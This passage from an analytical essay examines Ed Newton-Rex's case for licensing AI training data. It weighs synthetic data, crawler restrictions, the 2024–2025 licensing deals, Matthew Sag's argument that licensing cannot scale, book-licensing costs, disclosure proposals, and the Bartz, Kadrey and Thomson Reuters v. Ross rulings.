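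### Synthetic data

Newton-Rex's plan also includes synthetic data, which he said in his October 2024 talk is usually not under copyright. A month later, in his essay against opt-outs, he warned that the models producing it "are often themselves trained on copyrighted works". Fairly Trained addresses this by requiring the generating model to qualify too, but that rule also excludes the most capable generators.

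*It's All Training* (2026) shows how much models that generate synthetic text can contribute. It describes how PleIAs and its partners, the makers of Common Corpus, turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and worked reasoning. They used a version of Google's Gemma 3 to write questions and trained another model on examples from an unnamed leading model to answer them. Alibaba's Qwen3 helped with the arithmetic.

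A 600-million-parameter model trained on this material scored within 5 percentage points of Alibaba's model of the same size on multiple-choice tests, and within 1 point on open-ended ones, despite far less training. It beat otherwise identical models trained on ordinary Wikipedia text or educational documents by 11 to 17 points, but remained weak on questions that need broad knowledge of the web.

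Synthetic data can make a small amount of permitted text go much further. But Langlais and colleagues themselves class Gemma 3 with models trained on closed or restrictively licensed data, so synthetic text made with it would probably fail Fairly Trained's test. Even Common Corpus may have a milder version of this problem, because its makers corrected scanning errors with a tool built on Meta's Llama 3. The tool can rewrite text on badly damaged pages instead of just correcting it. The Common Pile's makers avoided this problem by excluding text written by language models.

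A developer could generate synthetic data with a model trained only on permitted text, such as Comma. This would satisfy Newton-Rex's objection, but the quality of synthetic data depends heavily on the model that generates it, and Comma is far weaker than the models PleIAs used.

### Whether scraping shrinks the supply

Newton-Rex also argues that unlicensed training is making text scarcer because publishers respond by blocking crawlers. He cites the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that examined 14,000 websites commonly used in AI training. Among the most valuable sites, the share restricting AI use through opt-outs or terms of service rose from 3% to between 20% and 33% in one year. Newton-Rex noted in his opt-out essay that the figure was only 5% across all the data in the collections the group studied. These figures depend heavily on how restriction is defined. Langlais and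 colleagues cite the same group's estimate that terms of service restrict 45% of C4, a widely used web collection.

Openly licensed text does not seem to have shrunk in the same way. Kandpal and colleagues extracted 3.9 billion words of it from their first Common Crawl snapshot (2013) and 4.7 billion from their last (2024), but the snapshots vary in size, so this is only a rough guide. They also estimate that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. However, more than 60% of the unfiltered collection is code, and they discarded about 95% of that code, so the amount of useful new text is probably growing more slowly than this estimate suggests.

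The restrictions mainly reduce the text that developers can take for free. A newspaper that blocks crawlers can still sell its archive, and may be more eager to once it no longer gives it away. The restrictions therefore make licensing more attractive compared with scraping, as Newton-Rex would hope, but they hurt researchers and small companies that relied on free text and cannot afford to replace it.

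## What the licensing deals of 2024 and 2025 show

Newton-Rex relies largely on a count of deals to show that owners will sell and that the two sides can agree on terms. In his 2024 talk he counted 27 major deals over the previous year. In December 2025 he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that AI companies and rights holders had struck at least 30 "massive deals" before 2025, and that he knew of many more the press had never reported.

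Even opponents of Newton-Rex's argument accept that AI companies have signed licensing deals. Matthew Sag, a law professor who thinks licensing will never supply language models, says the media deals began in July 2023, when the Associated Press licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI. OpenAI then signed with the Financial Times, Le Monde, News Corp, Condé Nast, Hearst and others, and Sag puts the total value of the deals at hundreds of millions of dollars. The deals show that owners of large archives are willing to sell, but how far this supports Newton-Rex's argument depends on what they sold.

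### What the companies bought

In an access deal, an AI company pays to receive content or to use it in a model's answers, but the deal might not include a training licence. Many news deals also cover retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up articles to answer a user's question. Other payments settle lawsuits.

| Deal | What the AI company mainly got | Permission to train? |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins with AI companies | Use of books at $5,000 each | Yes |
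| News Corp with OpenAI | Paywalled articles, and summaries of them in ChatGPT's answers | Unclear |
| Reddit with Google and OpenAI | Reliable delivery of users' posts | Yes, but Reddit does not own the copyright |
| Getty Images with Perplexity, an AI search company | High-quality images and the data describing them | No, according to Selhi |
| Authors with Anthropic | An end to a lawsuit over pirated books | No |

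The News Corp and Reddit entries follow Sag's reading. He says a company might pay for text it could scrape because a scraping program can break whenever a website changes its layout, and because scraping may breach the site's terms of service. He accepts that some of the deals cover permission to train, but doubts that any of them covers only that.

Reema Selhi, who gave evidence beside Newton-Rex, made a similar point on behalf of artists. She told the Lords that agreements with image banks are "content deals rather than copyright licences", and that many artists get nothing from them because AI companies do not think they need to clear the copyright. Her society holds a collection of about 200,000 high-quality images, including a few from the Andy Warhol Foundation that are available nowhere else, but no AI company wanted to pay for the collection. She assumed the companies could get what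 they needed elsewhere for free.

Newton-Rex's account of who buys is similar to hers. He said that, apart from the few developers that license everything, companies pay for data they cannot get from the internet, or to avoid a lawsuit they expect. So the deals are good evidence for his claim about sellers, but much weaker evidence about whether buyers will pay for permission when the work is already online and its owner is unlikely to sue.

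The Reddit deals support Newton-Rex's argument because they show that one contract can cover a vast number of writers. Reddit's users grant the company the right to sublicense their posts for AI training. Investors had cited social media threads as text nobody could reasonably license, because nobody could find all the writers. The deals are weaker on consent, because someone who accepted a website's terms years ago has agreed to AI training about as much as an artist who missed an email about opting out, and Newton-Rex does not think such an artist has agreed at all.

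### Sag's case that licensing does not scale

In *A handful of cherries does not make a sundae*, Sag argues that all these deals together cover a "tiny fraction" of the data that a leading language model needs. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Sag and his colleague Peter Yu calculated that the New York Times would take about 316,000 years to write that much.

That figure implies about 47 million tokens a year. A hundred newspapers of the same size, each with a century of back issues, would supply about 475 billion tokens, or 3% of Llama 3's training data. All of it would be journalism, and Sag thinks a general-purpose model needs variety as much as volume.

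He then explains why companies cannot simply sign more deals. A single book or post adds almost nothing to a model, so negotiating for it is not worth the cost. A deal with Condé Nast makes sense because one contract covers several magazines. But the number of owners that size is limited, and no one manages the rights to most writing.

A collective licence is the usual answer to this problem. Sag's example is ASCAP, an American society that collects fees when songs are performed in public. ASCAP knows which songs get played, and it pays nothing to members who have earned less than the cost of paying them. Nobody can yet trace which texts shaped a chatbot's answer, so Sag expects that a similar body for language models would have to split its income equally among everyone who ever posted online. If it collected $1 billion and 500 million people had a claim, each would be owed $2 before expenses.

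Newton-Rex replies that licensing never needed a single mechanism. He told the Lords that private marketplaces for training data already exist, including Created by Humans, TollBit and Defined.ai, and that some fragmentation is natural. This is a fair answer to the objection that the industry must design one system before developers can start paying, but it does not address Sag's point about writing that is worth less than the paperwork needed to license it.

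Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency already sells collective licences for books, journals and magazines. Its general counsel, Serena Dederding, told the same hearing that the agency hoped within the next year to launch a licence for training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and retrieval. It would cover only text, and authors and publishers would have to opt in. The bodies behind the agency represent more than 4,500 publishers and about 130,000 authors, many of whom lack the information or bargaining power to negotiate for themselves. Dederding said the strongest interest came from businesses that want small language models for their own use.

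An opt-in licence avoids one of Sag's worries, that collecting societies may be selling AI rights their members never gave them. It may also avoid the problem of tracing which works influenced an answer, because a society could pay according to which works a developer copied, as long as the developer disclosed its sources. But such a licence would mostly cover professional writing, leaving out Sag's social media users and most of the web.

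Sag's argument depends, as he says himself, on web-scale data being "truly necessary" for leading models. The experiments with free, permitted text suggest that volume and variety both matter, but no one has published a test of adding a large amount of bought text. Sag dismisses small licensed models as no evidence about the leading ones. That seems too strong, though the small models don't settle whether leading models need web-scale data.

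### What the books would cost

At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 per book, a library of 200,000 books would cost $1 billion. Newton-Rex said in his 2024 talk that companies spend up to $1 billion on computing for a single model, so a leading developer could buy that library for about what it spends on one training run. He thinks it is odd that companies pay so much for engineers and computers but expect to get data for free.

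The library would be small, however. At 100,000 words each, 200,000 books contain 20 billion words, or about 26 billion tokens, which is less than 0.2% of Llama 3's training data. A trillion words would take 10 million books and cost $50 billion, fifty times the computing bill, and would still be less than a tenth of that data.

At this fixed fee, a developer can therefore afford to license a carefully chosen part of a training set, but not most of it. The price might fall for bulk orders, or rise once owners realised that the developer needed their work.

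A revenue share would make the total affordable by making each payment small. If a developer took in $10 billion a year and gave 10% of it to the owners of those 10 million books, each book would earn $100 a year, split between author and publisher. Newton-Rex answers that creators still want the money. That is reasonable for an author with a dozen books, but someone who wrote three product reviews would be owed less than the bank's transfer fee.

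The cheapest plan would probably be to take much of the training data from free text, pay fixed fees for the most valuable books and journalism, and use a revenue share or collective licence for other published work. These sources would supply little of the informal writing that free collections lack, so a developer would also need more contracts like Reddit's or have to pay people to write.

### Why companies do not license

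Newton-Rex's explanation starts with habit. He told the Lords that OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early model that it did not sell, on 7,087 self-published books from the website Smashwords. For GPT-2, it collected 8 million documents by following links from popular Reddit posts. By GPT-3, it was using a set of books that he said turned out to be pirated.

EleutherAI, the research group that later helped build the Common Pile from openly licensed text, wanted outside researchers to have data like OpenAI's. It released the Pile, a collection that included almost 200,000 pirated books. Newton-Rex said that Meta, Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce and Bloomberg later used those books. He recalled that when someone working on the Pile wondered whether it was legal, a colleague replied that if they got caught, at least they would not be the only ones.

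He also thinks companies are waiting for the law to make payment unnecessary. In the United States, they hope courts will rule that training is fair use. He blamed the British government for telling the House of Commons at least nine times that the law on AI training was uncertain, while proposing an exception that would allow training unless owners opted out. He was "very confident" that some British companies had put off licensing as a result. Selhi's experience supports him, since the image companies she approached said they would wait for the government's decision. She also said Australia's decision to rule out such an exception had encouraged licensing there, though her evidence was anecdotal.

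These explanations make the companies' unwillingness to license look less like stubbornness. A company that may soon get training data for free has a good reason not to buy it today, especially when its investors are asking how it will compete with rivals that pay nothing. Newton-Rex seemed to accept this. When a committee member asked why companies needed a push if the market worked, he said they did need one and that it would probably come from lawsuits.

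### What he wants governments to do

Above all, he asks developers to disclose their training data in enough detail for an outsider to rebuild the dataset. They would have to say which existing collections they used, how they filtered them, and which web addresses they visited and when. A copyright owner could then check whether a work was included and ask to be paid.

A committee member said developers had repeatedly warned that such detail would be too expensive to collect. This surprised Newton-Rex, who said developers already keep these records because they will want them when they train the next model. OpenAI published a list of the 1,000 websites that supplied the most data for GPT-2. Selhi was willing to let companies disclose their sources to licensing bodies in confidence, but Newton-Rex wants the sources published because individual creators would otherwise never see them.

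Newton-Rex also wants the government to rule out any new copyright exception for text and data mining, the copying of works for computer analysis. When a committee member asked about the government's proposed Creative Content Exchange, he called it "a solution in search of a problem". He thinks the state has no need to run a market because private marketplaces already do the job, and he feared that ministers would use the exchange to make a new exception easier to accept. The chair said that the responsible ministers now had no preferred option. Newton-Rex welcomed the change but wanted them to say that the opt-out plan was wrong, not just that they had announced it too early.

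Disclosure would help with part of the problem Sag describes, because owners could come to the developer, which is cheaper than having the developer search for billions of owners. It would not help with writing whose owner never checks whether it was used.

### Owners who refuse

Newton-Rex told the Lords that rights holders are "very willing to license", but some are not. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* reports that Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers, asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to its legal material and that Thomson Reuters declined. The two companies were competitors, and as more publishers build their own AI products, more of them will have the same reason to refuse.

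Under a rule of permission first, a developer must do without any work whose owner refuses to license it. How much this matters depends on the product. If Sag is right that any single work adds almost nothing to a general-purpose model, then a single refusal does almost no harm, and his argument against licensing everything also implies that developers can manage without some works. Ross was in a harder position because it wanted one specialised source. It still had about ten million court opinions that anyone may copy, and could have paid lawyers, at greater expense, to write training questions from those alone.

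### How a licensing market changes the law

Because fair use depends partly on market harm, the licensing deals can affect a court's decision. If owners can sell training licences, a developer that copies without one has arguably deprived them of a sale. Later plaintiffs can cite each deal as some evidence that such a market exists, so a company that relies on fair use takes a legal risk when it pays for training rights. It has a reason to call the payment something else, which may be part of why so many contracts are for "access". The market-harm argument is also circular, because owners can sell training licences widely only if the law requires developers to buy them.

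Two federal judges in California considered the market for training licences in June 2025, and neither counted it against the developer. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup accepted that such a market might develop but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the authors' claim for lost licence fees as circular. He was much more worried that AI-written books would flood the market, and ruled for Meta largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of that. He also doubted that having to pay would halt the technology, writing that if the books were as necessary as the companies claimed, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

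The Ross case went the other way. In 2025 a Delaware court found that Ross had harmed the potential market for Westlaw content as training data, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee (2026). The dispute concerned headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion, and a contractor had used thousands of them to write roughly 25,000 training memos for Ross. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the decision. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

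Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, presents the ruling as a general rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, described the case more narrowly, as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She based the holding on the fact that Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She also noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions.

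The licensing market played a part in the ruling. Mills quotes the court as finding that the market for headnotes as AI training text "is rapidly developing", even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed them to anyone else and was using them to train its own products. That standard is easy for owners to meet, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost at once. But the ruling does not bind the California courts, and it concerned one owner and 2,243 headnotes. A later court could find a market for novels or news archives but none for forum posts. Developers would then have to license the works that are easiest to license and could go on scraping the rest.

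In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use but keeping pirated copies of them was not, so Anthropic still paid $1.5 billion to settle. Mills reports that the court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. The settlement pays about $3,100 a work for roughly 480,000 books. At HarperCollins's price, the same number of books would have cost $2.4 billion. Anthropic therefore paid less per book for having pirated them than it might have paid for permission, although it got no right to use them in future.

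The settlement is nevertheless awkward for a company that had told another court it could not license enough text "at any price". It shows that an AI developer can afford to pay a very large sum for books, and that lawyers can match payments to the rights holders of hundreds of thousands of books. However, published books have registration records and named publishers, which most of the text used to train Claude lacks.
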